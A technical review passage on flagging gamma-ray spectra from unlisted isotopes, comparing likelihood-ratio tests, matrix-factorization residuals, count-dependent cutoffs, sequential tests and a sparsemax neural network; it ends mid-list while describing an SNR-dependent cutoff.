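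When no source is present, the best-fitting contribution from the extra template would be negative about half the time. The fit then sets it to zero, which makes ℓ zero too. Half the values of ℓ are zero, and the other half follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. *A note on the asymptotic distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test statistic* (2025) traces this result to work by Herman Chernoff in 1954.

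For one false alarm in eight hours, or 1 in 28,800 spectra, this gives a threshold of 15.8, the value that a chi-squared variable exceeds with twice that probability. Bilton and colleagues instead set their thresholds from 55 hours of measured background and got 14.1 for caesium-137 and 14.4 for barium-133, fairly close to the theoretical value.

Searching for more isotopes produces more false alarms unless the threshold rises. By the same calculation, the threshold of 21.6 in Jones and colleagues' caesium example would produce a false alarm about every 165 hours with one template, or about every eight hours with 20 independent templates. *The asymptotic distribution of the likelihood ratio test statistic in two-peak discovery* (2025) explains that fitting two templates at once requires a different distribution for the test statistic, because either contribution or both may be zero.

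A high ℓ shows that adding a template improves the fit, but the fit may still be poor. Suppose a spectrum has 125 channels, all with plenty of counts. A good fit should leave a deviance of about 125, give or take 16. Fitting background alone leaves a deviance of 400, and adding caesium-137 lowers it to 340. The fall of 60 is easily enough for a caesium alarm, but 340 is still far above 125, so caesium and background together do not explain the spectrum. An unlisted isotope with a peak near 662 keV could produce this pattern. An out-of-distribution flag should therefore depend on the deviance that remains after the best template is added.

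### Learning the components from measurements

Software can also learn the components of a fit from measured spectra. Bilton and colleagues describe an early version that airborne survey teams used to remove noise. In *Analysis of Spectroscopic Radiation Portal Monitor Data Using Principal Components Analysis* (2006), Runkle, Tardiff and colleagues turned the idea into a test for unusual vehicles at an international border crossing.

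The researchers merged the detector's narrow channels into wider bins. A companion study at a US land crossing, *Anomaly Detection in Gamma-Ray Vehicle Spectra with Principal Components Analysis*, used 35 bins. Principal component analysis then found the combinations of bins that varied most among ordinary vehicles. For each new vehicle, the software calculated the Mahalanobis distance from the average vehicle. The test was more sensitive to the anomalous sources than to common nuisance sources with both sodium iodide and plastic detectors.

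Runkle and colleagues did anomaly detection, since they used ordinary traffic as their reference. The same calculation becomes an out-of-distribution test when the reference is a classifier's training spectra.

The Mahalanobis distance shows whether a spectrum contains an unusual amount of the familiar components. It can miss a new peak that those components do not describe, especially if the software keeps only a few of them. Later methods therefore measure the residual, which is the part of the spectrum that the components cannot reproduce. Bilton and colleagues test one such score, ‖y − ŷ‖/√N, where y is the measured spectrum, ŷ is its reconstruction and N is the total number of counts. Dividing by √N allows for the larger fluctuations in spectra with more counts.

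Principal components usually have negative values in some channels, so they cannot be the spectra of real sources. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) avoids this. Given a table Y with one measured spectrum per row, it finds two non-negative tables such that

Y ≈ AV

The rows of V are the learned components, and A gives the number of counts each component contributes to each spectrum. The algorithm improves A while holding V fixed, then improves V while holding A fixed, and repeats. It can minimize the Poisson deviance, which *Background and Anomaly Learning Methods for Static Gamma-ray Detectors* (2023) lists as an advantage over principal component analysis. But different starting values can lead to different components, and the developer must choose how many components to use.

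Bilton and colleagues were apparently the first to apply NMF to gamma spectra. They learned two components from 24 hours of one-second background spectra. Their anomaly score was the negative log probability of each channel's count under the fit, averaged over the channels. They then added caesium-137 or barium-133 counts to other measured backgrounds and found how strong a source had to be for 95% detection, allowing one false alarm in eight hours.

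The principal component score needed a caesium source 56% stronger than NMF did, but a barium source only 2% stronger. The two methods also used different scores, so NMF itself may not account for the whole difference. In a cleaner comparison, between two versions of NMF with the same score, the version that minimized squared error needed sources 4% to 11% stronger than the version that minimized deviance.

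Having the correct source template made a much bigger difference. With it, the likelihood-ratio test detected caesium at well under half the strength that the general anomaly score required, and barium at slightly under half. The general score needs a stronger source because it has to allow for chance fluctuations of any shape, while the likelihood-ratio test checks for only one shape. An unlisted source may therefore go undetected at a strength that would trigger an alarm for a listed one.

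### GAMMA_FLOW

GAMMA_FLOW uses the residual directly to detect unfamiliar isotopes. Rädle and colleagues call its method a supervised form of NMF because the components are fixed in advance. Each component is the average training spectrum of one isotope or of background, and non-negative least squares finds how much each contributes to the measured spectrum. The program scales these contributions to give proportions, and it multiplies the unscaled contributions by the components to rebuild a smooth spectrum. Ordinary laboratory computers can do this in real time.

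In the published example, four templates came from simulated spectra of americium-241, cobalt-60, caesium-137 and europium-152, and a fifth from measured background. Rädle and colleagues tested the model on measured spectra from a different detector, each containing background alone or with one isotope. It classified 94.8% correctly. All the misclassifications were between an isotope and background, typically when the source was near the limit of detection.

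That figure applies to isotopes on the list. For the test that left one isotope out of training, Rädle and colleagues ranked possible features for distinguishing the unknown spectra using a decision tree, which separates examples by a series of yes-or-no tests. The best feature was the cosine between the original spectrum and its reconstruction. They then plotted three quantities for different cutoffs: the share of all spectra sorted correctly, the share of flagged spectra that were really unknown, and the share of unknown spectra that were flagged. They judged any cutoff between 0.5 and 0.9 adequate.

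Such a wide range suggests that the unknown isotope in this example was easy to separate from the known ones. It doesn't establish a cutoff for other isotopes. Rädle and colleagues leave the choice of cutoff to users, who can repeat the test on their own data.

### How much of the spectrum must be unknown?

A simple calculation shows what these cutoffs mean. Suppose a fraction s of the counts comes from an unlisted isotope and the rest from one listed component, with no noise. Suppose also that the two signatures have equal norms ‖·‖ and that the unknown one is orthogonal to every template, meaning that they have no channels in common. The fit then recovers the known part exactly and none of the unknown part, so

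cos = (1 − s) / √[(1 − s)² + s²]

For an unknown share of 16%, the cosine is 0.84/√(0.7056 + 0.0256), or about 0.98. It falls below 0.9 only when the share exceeds about 33%, and below 0.5 only when the share exceeds about 63%.

Rädle and colleagues measured a spectrum with 16% caesium-137, an isotope on the list. The fit had a cosine of 0.99 and an explained variance of 98.14%. In the idealized calculation, an unlisted isotope with the same share would give a cosine of 0.98. No cutoff between 0.5 and 0.9 would flag either spectrum, although the software's answer would be right only for the first.

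The assumption of equal norms matters because a sharply peaked signature has a larger norm than a broad one with the same number of counts. If the unknown's norm is three times that of the known component, a share of 14% lowers the cosine to 0.9. If the unknown's norm is half that of the known component, the share must reach 49%. A cosine cutoff therefore corresponds to different source strengths for different isotopes, even without noise.

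### Spectra that known templates can reproduce

Real signatures are never orthogonal, because their scattering continua overlap. If the unknown signature has a cosine of 0.8 with the known component in the example above, the fit absorbs much of the unknown as extra counts from the known component. The unknown share then has to reach about 70%, instead of 33%, before the cosine between the spectrum and its fit falls to 0.9. A cutoff of 0.5 would never flag this isotope, because even its pure spectrum would score 0.8.

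The method's main weakness is that it can miss an unfamiliar isotope whose spectrum closely resembles a mixture of listed ones. The residual contains only the part of a signature that the templates cannot reproduce, so such an isotope leaves almost no residual, and the software gives a wrong answer with a good fit. Rädle and colleagues also warn that their program can confuse isotopes with similar spectra.

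When Phan and colleagues altered the shapes of the spectra without adapting the templates, unmixing falsely identified at least one isotope in 12.2% of the spectra. Adding these isotopes to the fit also reduced the residual, which removed part of the evidence that the templates were wrong.

Background components can absorb an unfamiliar source too. Salathe and colleagues fit background with six components, one of which is a 511 keV peak produced by cosmic rays. Fluorine-18 has its main peak at the same energy, so this component could account for much of a PET patient's spectrum. But the component's contribution would be far above normal, and a Mahalanobis distance on the fitted contributions could reveal this, so it makes sense to check them as well as the residual.

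Natural sources are harder to separate from the background because they closely resemble it. Jones and colleagues add a penalty that favors background components over source templates in the fit. This suppresses false alarms from NORM, but it also worsened detection of radium-226 in field tests.

Adding more templates reduces the residual for familiar spectra, but it also lets the software fit more unfamiliar ones. Bilton and colleagues note that the ability to detect anomalies disappears as the number of components approaches the number of channels. Flexible templates involve the same trade-off. Phan and colleagues (2026) analyse a method that adjusts the templates' shapes to the measurement conditions. This avoids needless flags on altered spectra of known isotopes, but it could also help the software fit the spectrum of an unknown isotope.

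### Looking at energy regions separately

Some unfamiliar spectra clearly differ from known signatures in only a few channels, and a measure of fit over the whole spectrum dilutes the mismatch. Suppose an unknown peak covers eight of 125 channels and adds 40 to the deviance. With plenty of counts, the deviance over n channels normally fluctuates by about √(2n). The extra 40 is only 2.5 times the normal fluctuation for the whole spectrum, but 10 times the normal fluctuation for the eight channels alone.

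Dividing the spectrum into regions and testing each one makes such a peak easier to find. The thresholds have to be stricter, because each region is another chance for a false alarm. With 15 independent regions, an overall false-alarm rate of 1% allows only about 0.07% for each.

Bilton and colleagues tested a narrower version that checks for excess counts only at the peaks of particular isotopes. For caesium-137, it predicts the background between 632 and 670 keV from two neighbouring windows at higher energies, where the source's scattered gamma rays do not appear. The score is (r − r̂)/√r̂, where r is the measured count and r̂ is the predicted count. Sources had to be about twice as strong to be detected as with the likelihood-ratio test, because this version ignores most of the spectrum. It also has no window for unexpected peaks, so a search for unlisted isotopes needs windows that cover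 the whole energy range.

Another option is to exclude energies where the templates are known to be inaccurate. *Background characterization in the PIKACHU Phase 1 search for two-neutrino double-beta decay* (2026), from a physics experiment on gadolinium-160, starts one of its fits at 860 keV because the background model does not match the measured spectrum below that energy. This keeps the mismatch from distorting the fit, but in a security detector the same cut would discard the main peaks of technetium-99m, fluorine-18 and caesium-137.

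Fitting each region independently can let the software reproduce more unfamiliar spectra with known templates. Cobalt-60's two peaks have a fixed ratio, and its continuum must match them. If the software can choose a different amount of cobalt for each region, it can use the continuum in one region without the peaks in another. A safer design fits the whole spectrum with a single set of contributions and then examines the residual region by region. Weighting the channels by their expected noise also helps by giving low-noise, high-energy regions more influence. But if a mixture of templates reproduces an unknown signature exactly, the residual is zero in every region, and no choice of weights will reveal it.

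## How do low counts change the rates of false alarms and misses?

Counting noise leaves a residual even when every isotope in a spectrum has a template. When counts are low, this residual can be as large as one from an isotope without a template. A developer therefore has to work out how large a residual to expect from noise at each count level before treating a residual as evidence of an isotope without a template.

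### Why a fixed cutoff fails

Suppose a familiar spectrum has N counts spread evenly over M channels, apart from noise, and the software compares it with its own noise-free template. The sum of the squared channel counts is about N²/M from the flat shape plus N(1 − 1/M) from the noise. The cosine similarity is then about

cos ≈ 1/√(1 + (M − 1)/N)

Counts in real spectra are spread unevenly across channels. The formula still works if M is replaced by 1/Σpₘ², where pₘ is the fraction of the template's counts that fall in channel m.

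Jensen-Shannon divergence has a similar approximation. A familiar spectrum with K channels has an average χ² of K − 1. Dividing by 8N, as in the previous section, gives the average divergence in natural logarithms:

JSD ≈ (K − 1)/(8N)

The table applies both formulas to a familiar spectrum with 100 evenly filled channels.

| Counts | Cosine similarity | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.124 |
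| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.0124 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.0012 |

At 100 counts, the familiar spectrum scores 0.71. In the previous section's idealized calculation, a noise-free spectrum gets the same score when half its counts come from an unlisted isotope.

Rädle and colleagues judged that any cosine cutoff between 0.5 and 0.9 was adequate for their example. With 100 evenly filled channels and 300 counts, roughly what a detector might record in a second, a familiar spectrum has an average cosine of 0.87, and a cutoff of 0.9 would flag about 99% of such spectra. At 10,000 counts, the same cutoff would almost never flag a familiar spectrum, but it would also miss the previous section's unlisted isotope, which has a 16% share and a cosine of about 0.98. Raising the cutoff to 0.99 would catch that isotope but also flag practically every familiar spectrum of 1,000 counts. Van Omen and Morrow found the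 same problem with their reconstruction error, so they fitted a cutoff that varies with SNR.

The formula for the divergence is inaccurate when channels average only a few counts. At 100 counts in 100 channels, the true average divergence is about 0.17, a third higher than the formula gives. At 10 counts, the formula gives 1.24, which is above the divergence's maximum of log 2, or 0.69. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, so it falls more slowly, halving each time the counts quadruple.

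### Deviance at low counts

Poisson deviance allows for counting noise, and a single cutoff from the chi-squared distribution works when all the channels have plenty of counts, because each channel then adds about 1 to the deviance on average. *A comparison of methods for Poisson regression in the presence of background* (2026) explains that this average can be far below 1 when a channel's expected count is less than about one, and somewhat above 1 when the expected count is a few.

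Kaastra (2017), in *On the use of C-stat in testing models for X-ray spectra*, gives the exact average for a channel with an expected count of μ:

C(μ) = 2 Σₖ P(k; μ) [μ − k + k log(k/μ)]

where P(k; μ) is the Poisson probability of recording k counts. The average is 0.09 when μ is 0.01, 0.47 when μ is 0.1, 1.15 when μ is 1 and 1.02 when μ is 10. An almost empty channel adds little because it usually records nothing.

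Low counts can raise or lower the false-alarm rate, even for the same measurement. One example is a one-second familiar spectrum with 300 counts, spread evenly, and a chi-squared cutoff intended to flag 1% of such spectra. The table uses Kaastra's formulas for the average and variance.

| | 256 channels | 1,024 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Expected counts per channel | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Chi-squared cutoff | 312 | 1,132 |
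| Actual average deviance | 297 | 852 |
| Typical fluctuation | 20 | 26 |
| Actual false-alarm rate | about 23% | practically zero |

With 1,024 channels, the low false-alarm rate comes with more misses. An unfamiliar spectrum has to add about 280 to the deviance to have a 50% chance of being flagged, whereas 60 would be enough with a cutoff set correctly for a 1% false-alarm rate. A real spectrum combines both situations, because its low-energy channels may have several counts each while most of its high-energy channels are empty.

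Cutoffs based on the normal distribution are also unreliable for counts in a narrow energy region. *Gamma-ray burst detection with Poisson-FOCuS and other trigger algorithms* (2023) notes that they may cause extra false detections when the expected background is small, and uses an average of 4.5 counts as an example. For one false alarm in 28,800 spectra, the normal distribution puts the cutoff 3.98 standard deviations above the average, or at 13 counts in this example. But a Poisson count with that average reaches 13 in about one spectrum in 1,240, or nearly three times an hour at one spectrum per second. The correct cutoff is 16 counts. A deviance cutoff of 15.8, the value for testing one template, also gives 16.

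### How the evidence for an unknown isotope grows

Misses depend on how fast a real mismatch outgrows the noise. Suppose an unlisted isotope supplies a share f of the counts. The fit absorbs part of its signature, leaving a difference of f·dₘ in channel m, where dₘ is the part that the listed templates cannot reproduce. *Background and Anomaly Learning Methods for Static Gamma-ray Detectors* shows that the Poisson measure of misfit is about N times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), between the normalized spectrum p and its model q. For small differences, this means that the unknown isotope adds about

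N f² Σₘ dₘ²/qₘ

to the deviance. The sum depends on how distinctive the isotope is, and the rest depends only on the number of counts and the isotope's share of them. Halving the share reduces the evidence to a quarter, so detection then needs four times the counts. If the detector and the source stay where they are, it needs four times as long.

Template errors follow the same formula. An error of about 3% in every channel adds 9 to the deviance of a familiar spectrum with 10,000 counts, 90 at 100,000 counts and 900 at a million. A test that assumes perfect templates will therefore flag familiar spectra more often as the counts increase. *Maximum-likelihood regression with systematic errors for astronomy and the physical sciences* (2025) extends the Poisson deviance to allow for such errors. The developer still has to estimate the size of the error, and too large an allowance will hide weak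 unknown isotopes no matter how long the measurement lasts.

### The price of testing for any misfit

A test for any misfit needs stronger evidence than a test for one named template. An idealized calculation of the difference uses a spectrum with 129 channels, as in Jones and colleagues' simulated data, and allows one false alarm in eight hours at one spectrum per second. It assumes that there are enough counts for the chi-squared distribution to apply and that the reference spectrum is known exactly.

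1. For any misfit, the deviance of a familiar spectrum averages 129, and the cutoff is about 203.
2. An unknown source must add about 75 to the deviance to have even odds of exceeding that cutoff.
3. For one named template, the cutoff is 15.8, and a source that adds about 15.8 has even odds.

At a fixed share, the evidence is proportional to N, so the general test needs about 4.7 times as many counts for a 50% chance of detection and about 3.7 times as many for a 95% chance.

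The next table converts this to seconds for an invented isotope whose counts are spread evenly over a tenth of the channels. The background is spread evenly over all the channels, the detector records 300 counts per second in total, and the cutoffs stay the same.

| Unknown share of counts | Any misfit | One named template |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 830 counts (3 seconds) | 180 counts (0.6 seconds) |
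| 5% | 3,300 counts (11 seconds) | 700 counts (2 seconds) |
| 2.5% | 13,300 counts (44 seconds) | 2,800 counts (9 seconds) |

The gap is smaller in terms of source strength. With a fixed measuring time and background, the evidence for a weak source grows with the square of its strength, so a factor of 4.7 in counts corresponds to a factor of about 2.2 in strength. This is close to the factor of just over two that Bilton and colleagues found for barium-133 in 2019.

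Bilton, Joshi and colleagues (2021) later reported a broadly similar result in *Neural Network Approaches for Mobile Spectroscopic Gamma-Ray Source Detection*. They added simulated sources to the background recorded by a simulated moving detector, then compared networks that detect any departure from background with networks trained to identify 17 isotopes. All were set to about one false alarm in eight hours. On average, sources had to be roughly 1.5 to 3 times as strong for the general networks to detect 95% of them. The networks also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't show how much of this gap is due to generality alone.

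To keep the overall rate the same, Bilton and colleagues gave each of the 17 isotopes a seventeenth of the allowed false alarms. In the idealized calculation, this raises the evidence needed in a test for a named isotope from 15.8 to only about 21. Searching a library of templates therefore still requires much less evidence than searching for every possible spectral shape, although it may miss an isotope that resembles none of the templates.

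Merging channels reduces the amount an unknown source must add to the deviance for the general test to detect it. With 32 channels instead of 129, the source needs to add only about 43. But wide channels combine a narrow peak with more of the surrounding background, which weakens the evidence from the peak. The best channel width depends on the detector's resolution.

### False alarms per spectrum and per hour

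If a detector produces a new, non-overlapping spectrum every t seconds and each familiar one has a probability p of a false alarm, then

false alarms per hour = 3,600 p/t

At one spectrum per second, the limit of one false alarm in eight hours corresponds to a false-alarm probability of p = 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ per spectrum. A 1% probability would produce 36 false alarms an hour, or 288 in eight hours. With separate ten-second spectra, the same limit allows a probability ten times as high, 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ per spectrum.

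These rates are averages. If false alarms are independent and average one per shift, a shift has a 37% chance of having none and a 26% chance of having two or more. False alarms also add up across detectors. *Background and Anomaly Learning Methods for Static Gamma-ray Detectors* uses data from an array of 19 detectors at road intersections in Northern Virginia. Someone monitoring that array would receive 57 false alarms a day if each detector produced one every eight hours, and 684 an hour if each produced one spectrum per second with a 1% false alarm rate.

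If software checks four time windows each second, setting the false-alarm probability for each window to a quarter of the allowed total keeps the overall rate within the limit. This is stricter than necessary when the windows overlap, because they share counts and tend to trigger together.

### Cutoffs that depend on counts

Kaastra's formulas provide a simple replacement for the fixed cutoff. The software adds up the expected contribution C(μ) of every channel and the variance V(μ) of each contribution, then sets

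cutoff = Σₘ C(μₘ) + z √(Σₘ V(μₘ))

where z determines the false-alarm rate. For a rate of 1%, z is 2.33. In the earlier example, the 1% cutoff becomes about 344 for 256 channels and 912 for 1,024. The calculation takes hardly any time, so it adds no delay.

Kaastra tested this method on simulated X-ray spectra of a galaxy cluster and a star, drawing 1,000 spectra at each brightness. With more than about 30 counts in the whole spectrum, the simulated 90% and 95% cutoffs were close to the calculated ones. This suggests the formula works for false-alarm rates of a few percent, but 1,000 spectra are too few to test a rate of one in 28,800. The formula assumes a normal distribution, while the real one has a longer upper tail. Even with plenty of counts in all 129 channels, the formula gives a cutoff of 193 instead of 203 for that rate, which would cause a false alarm about every 70 minutes instead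 of every eight hours.

For such rare events, a developer can simulate the null distribution, the spread of scores that familiar spectra produce. The developer chooses a count level, draws many familiar spectra with Poisson noise, and fits each one exactly as the software will in use. The cutoff for that level is the score that only the permitted fraction of these spectra exceed. Repeating this at other count levels gives a curve of cutoffs. The method works for cosine similarity, divergence or any other score, and it captures the effects of fitting, such as template weights that cannot go below zero.

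The number of simulations needed to set a cutoff rises as the permitted false-alarm rate falls. Soumagnac, Ofek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast and accurate false-alarm probabilities for linear detection statistics in Poisson noise* that, for a false-alarm probability p, about 1/p simulations are needed to produce one false alarm on average. At a permitted rate of one in 28,800, a cutoff based on about 100 false alarms requires about 2.9 million simulated spectra at every count level.

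Total counts may not be enough to choose the right cutoff, because two familiar spectra with the same total can have different shapes and noise. Simulating from the fitted mixture for each new spectrum would solve this, but it is too slow for live use. In Bilton and colleagues' 2021 study, one NMF test against background took 0.37 milliseconds. At that speed, 28,800 fits would take more than ten seconds, so most systems that produce a spectrum every second would need to calculate their cutoffs in advance.

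Soumagnac and colleagues avoid simulation for scores that are weighted sums of the channel counts. If each count in channel m adds a weight wₘ, the score is the sum of a random number of random weights, which statisticians call a compound Poisson variable. After rounding the weights to multiples of a small step, the program can build up the whole distribution from zero:

P₀ = exp[Λ(h₀ − 1)]

Pⱼ = (Λ/j) Σₖ k hₖ Pⱼ₋ₖ

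Here Λ is the expected total count, hₖ is the probability that one count has a weight of k steps, and Pⱼ is the probability of a total score of j steps. The sum runs from k = 1 to j. This version requires non-negative weights, but one based on Fourier transforms also allows negative weights. In an example with small astronomical images, the Fourier version took 30 milliseconds, while simulation took ten seconds or more.

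The method suits a search for one named source over a known background. If the source is expected to add sₘ counts to bₘ background counts, the best weights are log(1 + sₘ/bₘ). The method does not directly cover deviance, cosine similarity or Jensen-Shannon divergence, because these are not weighted sums. Setting a cutoff for flagging any misfit therefore still requires simulations or measured spectra.

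All these cutoffs control false alarms without adding evidence. For short measurements, the correct cutoff has to be loose, so a weak unknown isotope will usually go undetected. Reducing misses without accepting more false alarms requires a more specific test or more counts.

### Longer measurements

Adding ten one-second spectra gives ten times the counts. If a source stays in view throughout, the evidence for it also grows tenfold, and the SNR grows by a factor of √10. However, the operator may have to wait up to ten seconds for the result.

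A longer window can lower the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) when a source passes quickly. Suppose the source is in view for two seconds, and define SNR as S/√B, where S is the number of source counts and B is the number of background counts. A two-second window centred on the source gives 1.41 times the SNR of a one-second window. A ten-second window gives only 0.63 times the SNR of the one-second window, because eight of its seconds contain only background.

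Jones and colleagues deal with this by running several window lengths at once. They found that a combination of short (1 to 3 seconds), medium (4 to 6 seconds) and long (7 to 10 seconds) windows gave enough flexibility. Background models trained on one-second spectra worked on the longer windows with no noticeable loss. A strong source can trigger the shortest window immediately, while the longer windows collect more counts from a weak one. Computing time rises roughly in proportion to the number of windows.

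*Poisson-FOCuS* (2022) extends this with an algorithm for detecting gamma-ray bursts in satellite data. The algorithm is mathematically equivalent to searching every possible window length, but requires less computation than checking a grid of windows. It searches for bursts in the number of counts, so it could monitor an energy region but would not by itself compare the shapes of whole spectra.

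### Sequential tests

A sequential test decides after each new spectrum whether to raise an alarm or keep collecting. Madrid Padilla, Athey and colleagues (2016), in *Sequential nonparametric tests for a change in distribution*, developed one for changes in the shape of a gamma spectrum. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which compares cumulative distributions. F₀(j) is the share of background counts expected in channels 1 to j, and F(j) is the measured share. For a window with N counts, the statistic is

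Δ = √N maxⱼ |F₀(j) − F(j)|

At each step, the program calculates Δ for the latest spectrum, the latest two combined, the latest three, and so on up to L steps. It raises an alarm if the largest value reaches a threshold c. The expected number of false alarms in T steps is at most

2TL exp(−2c²)

With windows of up to 50 steps, a limit of one false alarm in 1,000 steps gives a threshold of c = 2.4. A limit of one in 28,800 steps raises the threshold only to 2.73. Neither value depends on the shape of the background, so no simulation is needed.

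Madrid Padilla and colleagues also prove that detection is nearly certain once the window contains about (2c/d)² counts recorded after the change, where d is the largest difference between the old and new cumulative distributions. Because d is proportional to the share of counts from the new source, halving that share quadruples the counts needed. Reducing the false-alarm limit from one in 1,000 steps to one in 28,800 increases the required counts by only about 29%.

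They tested the method by combining background measured on a university campus with spectra from small caesium-137 and cobalt-60 sources. The table gives the average delay for the weakest source signals tested, at a rate of about one false alarm in 1,000 steps. Multiplying the delay by the expected counts per step gives the approximate total counts needed.

| Counts per step | Caesium delay | Caesium total | Cobalt delay | Cobalt total |
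|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 111.2 steps | 11,100 counts | 21.1 steps | 2,100 counts |
| 500 | 19.6 steps | 9,800 counts | 4.9 steps | 2,500 counts |
| 1,000 | 9.4 steps | 9,400 counts | 2.9 steps | 2,900 counts |

The delays fall sharply as the count rate rises, but the totals change much less. A larger detector shortens the delay mainly by collecting the same evidence faster.

The sequential test was faster than every alternative in these caesium and cobalt simulations. At 500 counts per step, it needed 19.6 steps for the caesium source and 4.9 for the cobalt source, while a likelihood-ratio test needed 27.4 and 31.0. The likelihood-ratio test had to estimate a separate rate in each of 2,048 channels, which probably explains much of its disadvantage. When the form of the change was known, a likelihood-ratio test designed for it was faster than the sequential test. In a simulation where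 the average of a bell-shaped distribution shifted slightly, the likelihood-ratio test took 12.1 steps and the sequential test took 32.8.

In a small field experiment, the researchers drove a golf cart carrying a detector around a campus, past a weak caesium-137 check source. The sequential test raised an alarm in all eight runs, between 10 and 110 seconds after each run began, while the likelihood-ratio test missed the source in one run. The allowed false-alarm rate was one in 175 two-second steps, or about one every six minutes. Meeting a limit of one in eight hours would require a higher threshold, which would lengthen the delays.

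The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses only the shape of the spectrum. *Detecting changes in maps of gamma spectra with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests* (2015) recommends this because total count rates vary widely between detectors and with detector height above the ground. Ignoring the count rate makes the test easier to move between vehicles, but it also discards any sudden rise in the rate that could have strengthened the evidence.

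The published test detects departures from a known background. To flag out-of-distribution spectra, it would have to replace F₀ with the best mixture of the classifier's templates, fitted to the same counts. Fitting brings the observed and template cumulative curves closer together, so the published threshold would be stricter than necessary and cause extra misses. Developers could recover some of the lost sensitivity by simulating the whole sequence of fits and windows to set a new threshold.

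## How can a network that estimates isotope proportions flag spectra it cannot explain?

A subspace fit searches for the best mixture of templates for each spectrum. A neural network can do most of this computation in advance by learning during training to estimate the proportions directly. But it returns proportions even for spectra unlike any in its training set, so Van Omen and Morrow check its estimates. They multiply the estimated proportions by the templates to rebuild the spectrum, then compare the result with the measurement. If the two differ too much, the software flags the spectrum.

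The network's mixture may not be the one that best fits the spectrum, so a large error can mean either that the templates lack an isotope or that the network misjudged a mixture of isotopes they include. The answer is less reliable in both cases, but the flag doesn't show an operator which one occurred.

### From proportions back to a spectrum

Before a spectrum reaches the network, the software merges its 1,024 channels into 256 and subtracts an estimate of the background. It then sets negative channels to zero and scales the spectrum to sum to one. The network therefore estimates each isotope's share of the source counts alone, whereas Rädle and colleagues' program includes background as a component.

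The network has two hidden layers, with 173 and 63 units, and an output for each of six isotopes: americium-241, barium-133, cobalt-60, europium-152, californium-252 and uranium-232. Van Omen and Morrow also tried random forests, boosted decision trees and convolutional networks, which performed about as well. They chose the simple network because it is easy to build into other devices. It has 55,807 parameters, trains in about ten minutes and processes more than 50,000 spectra per second on an eight-core processor.

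If x is the prepared spectrum and ŷ is the list of estimated proportions, the reconstruction is

x̂ = Dŷ

where each column of D is the template of one isotope. Van Omen and Morrow call D a dictionary. It has no background column, because the software has already subtracted the background.

The network turns raw scores into proportions using a function called sparsemax instead of softmax. Softmax gives every isotope on the list at least a small share, even though most spectra contain only a few of them. Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and replaces negative results with zero. The amount is set so that the remaining values sum to one. For scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, softmax gives 48%, 32% and 20%, while sparsemax subtracts 0.3 and gives 70%, 30% and exactly zero.

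Sparsemax can set some isotope proportions to exactly zero, but it doesn't make the network better at flagging unfamiliar spectra. The code in Sandia National Laboratories' *Module riid.losses.sparsemax* shows that its output, like softmax's, depends only on the differences between scores, so only the reconstruction can reveal an unlisted isotope.

### Weighing two kinds of error

During training, the network adjusts its weights to minimize

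L = (1 − β) tanh[5 S(y, ŷ)] + β JSD(Dŷ, x)

S is the sparsemax loss, which measures how far the estimated proportions ŷ are from the true proportions y. JSD compares the reconstruction with the input spectrum. β, a number between zero and one, sets the balance between proportion error and reconstruction error. Van Omen and Morrow call this loss semi-supervised because the reconstruction error can be computed without labels, although every spectrum in their training set is labeled.

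The sparsemax loss has no upper limit, so the training objective multiplies it by five and applies the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, to keep it between zero and one. The factor of five makes the proportion and reconstruction errors similar in size. It also makes the proportion error level off quickly, with a sparsemax loss of 0.1 becoming 0.46 and a loss of 0.5 becoming 0.99. When an estimate is badly wrong, most of the training signal therefore comes from the reconstruction error.

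An invented example shows what β does. Suppose the network could settle on either of two estimates for a training spectrum.

| | Proportion error (after tanh) | Reconstruction error | Loss at β = 0.5 | Loss at β = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.160 | 0.062 |
| Estimate B | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.130 | 0.081 |

At β = 0.5, training favours B, whose proportions are closer to the truth, but raising β to 0.85 makes it favour A, which reconstructs the spectrum better. Without noise and with perfect templates, the true proportions would minimize both errors, so β would hardly matter. The two errors conflict because noise can make a wrong mixture fit better than the right one, and because a small network cannot estimate every mixture exactly.

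With β at zero, the loss does not directly penalize reconstruction error, so even familiar spectra may have errors large enough to hide an unlisted isotope. Training with β at one ignores the labels, and the network may confuse isotopes with similar templates. Van Omen and Morrow trained 105 networks with β values across this range and plotted the reconstruction and proportion errors on simulated spectra. They picked 0.85 by eye because it gave low reconstruction errors without noticeably worsening the proportions. They did not base the choice on how many unfamiliar spectra each network caught, so another value might produce a better flag.

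In an earlier project poster, *BALDR*, Morrow, Handley and colleagues (2022) found that adding the reconstruction term improved the proportion estimates only marginally, while sparsemax consistently beat the usual cross-entropy loss. They expected reconstruction error to reveal new sources only if those sources differed enough from the templates, which is more likely with a small dictionary.

Van Omen and Morrow call their reconstruction error the Jensen-Shannon distance, but the formula they give is for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which also appears in Kornia's *Distributions*, the documentation of an image-processing library. The distance is the square root of the divergence. The function is named a divergence in Sandia's own code, so the network probably minimized the divergence.

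Confusing the divergence with its square root, the distance, has little effect on flags, because taking a square root does not change which spectra have the largest errors. The confusion matters more to anyone who reuses β. A divergence of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of 0.1, which would contribute ten times as much to the loss, so a β of 0.85 balances the loss very differently depending on which quantity the program uses.

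### A cutoff that follows the signal-to-noise ratio

According to Van Omen and Morrow, familiar low-count spectra have large reconstruction errors because the network cannot estimate proportions accurately from a weak signal.

Setting negative channels to zero probably adds to the problem. After background subtraction, a channel that the source does not reach should average zero, with fluctuations above and below. Removing the negative values leaves only the upward fluctuations, for which the dictionary has no template. If a background of 18,000 counts is spread evenly over 256 channels and the source occupies only a few of them, these fluctuations add up to about 860 spurious counts. At an SNR of 5, the lowest in the training set, the source itself contributes only about 670.

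To set the cutoff, Van Omen and Morrow used a separate set of 100,000 simulated spectra containing only listed isotopes:

1. They sorted the spectra by SNR, defined as S/√B, and divided them into 15 groups of equal size.
2. In each group, they found the average SNR and the reconstruction error that only 1% of the spectra exceeded.
3. They drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the 15 points.

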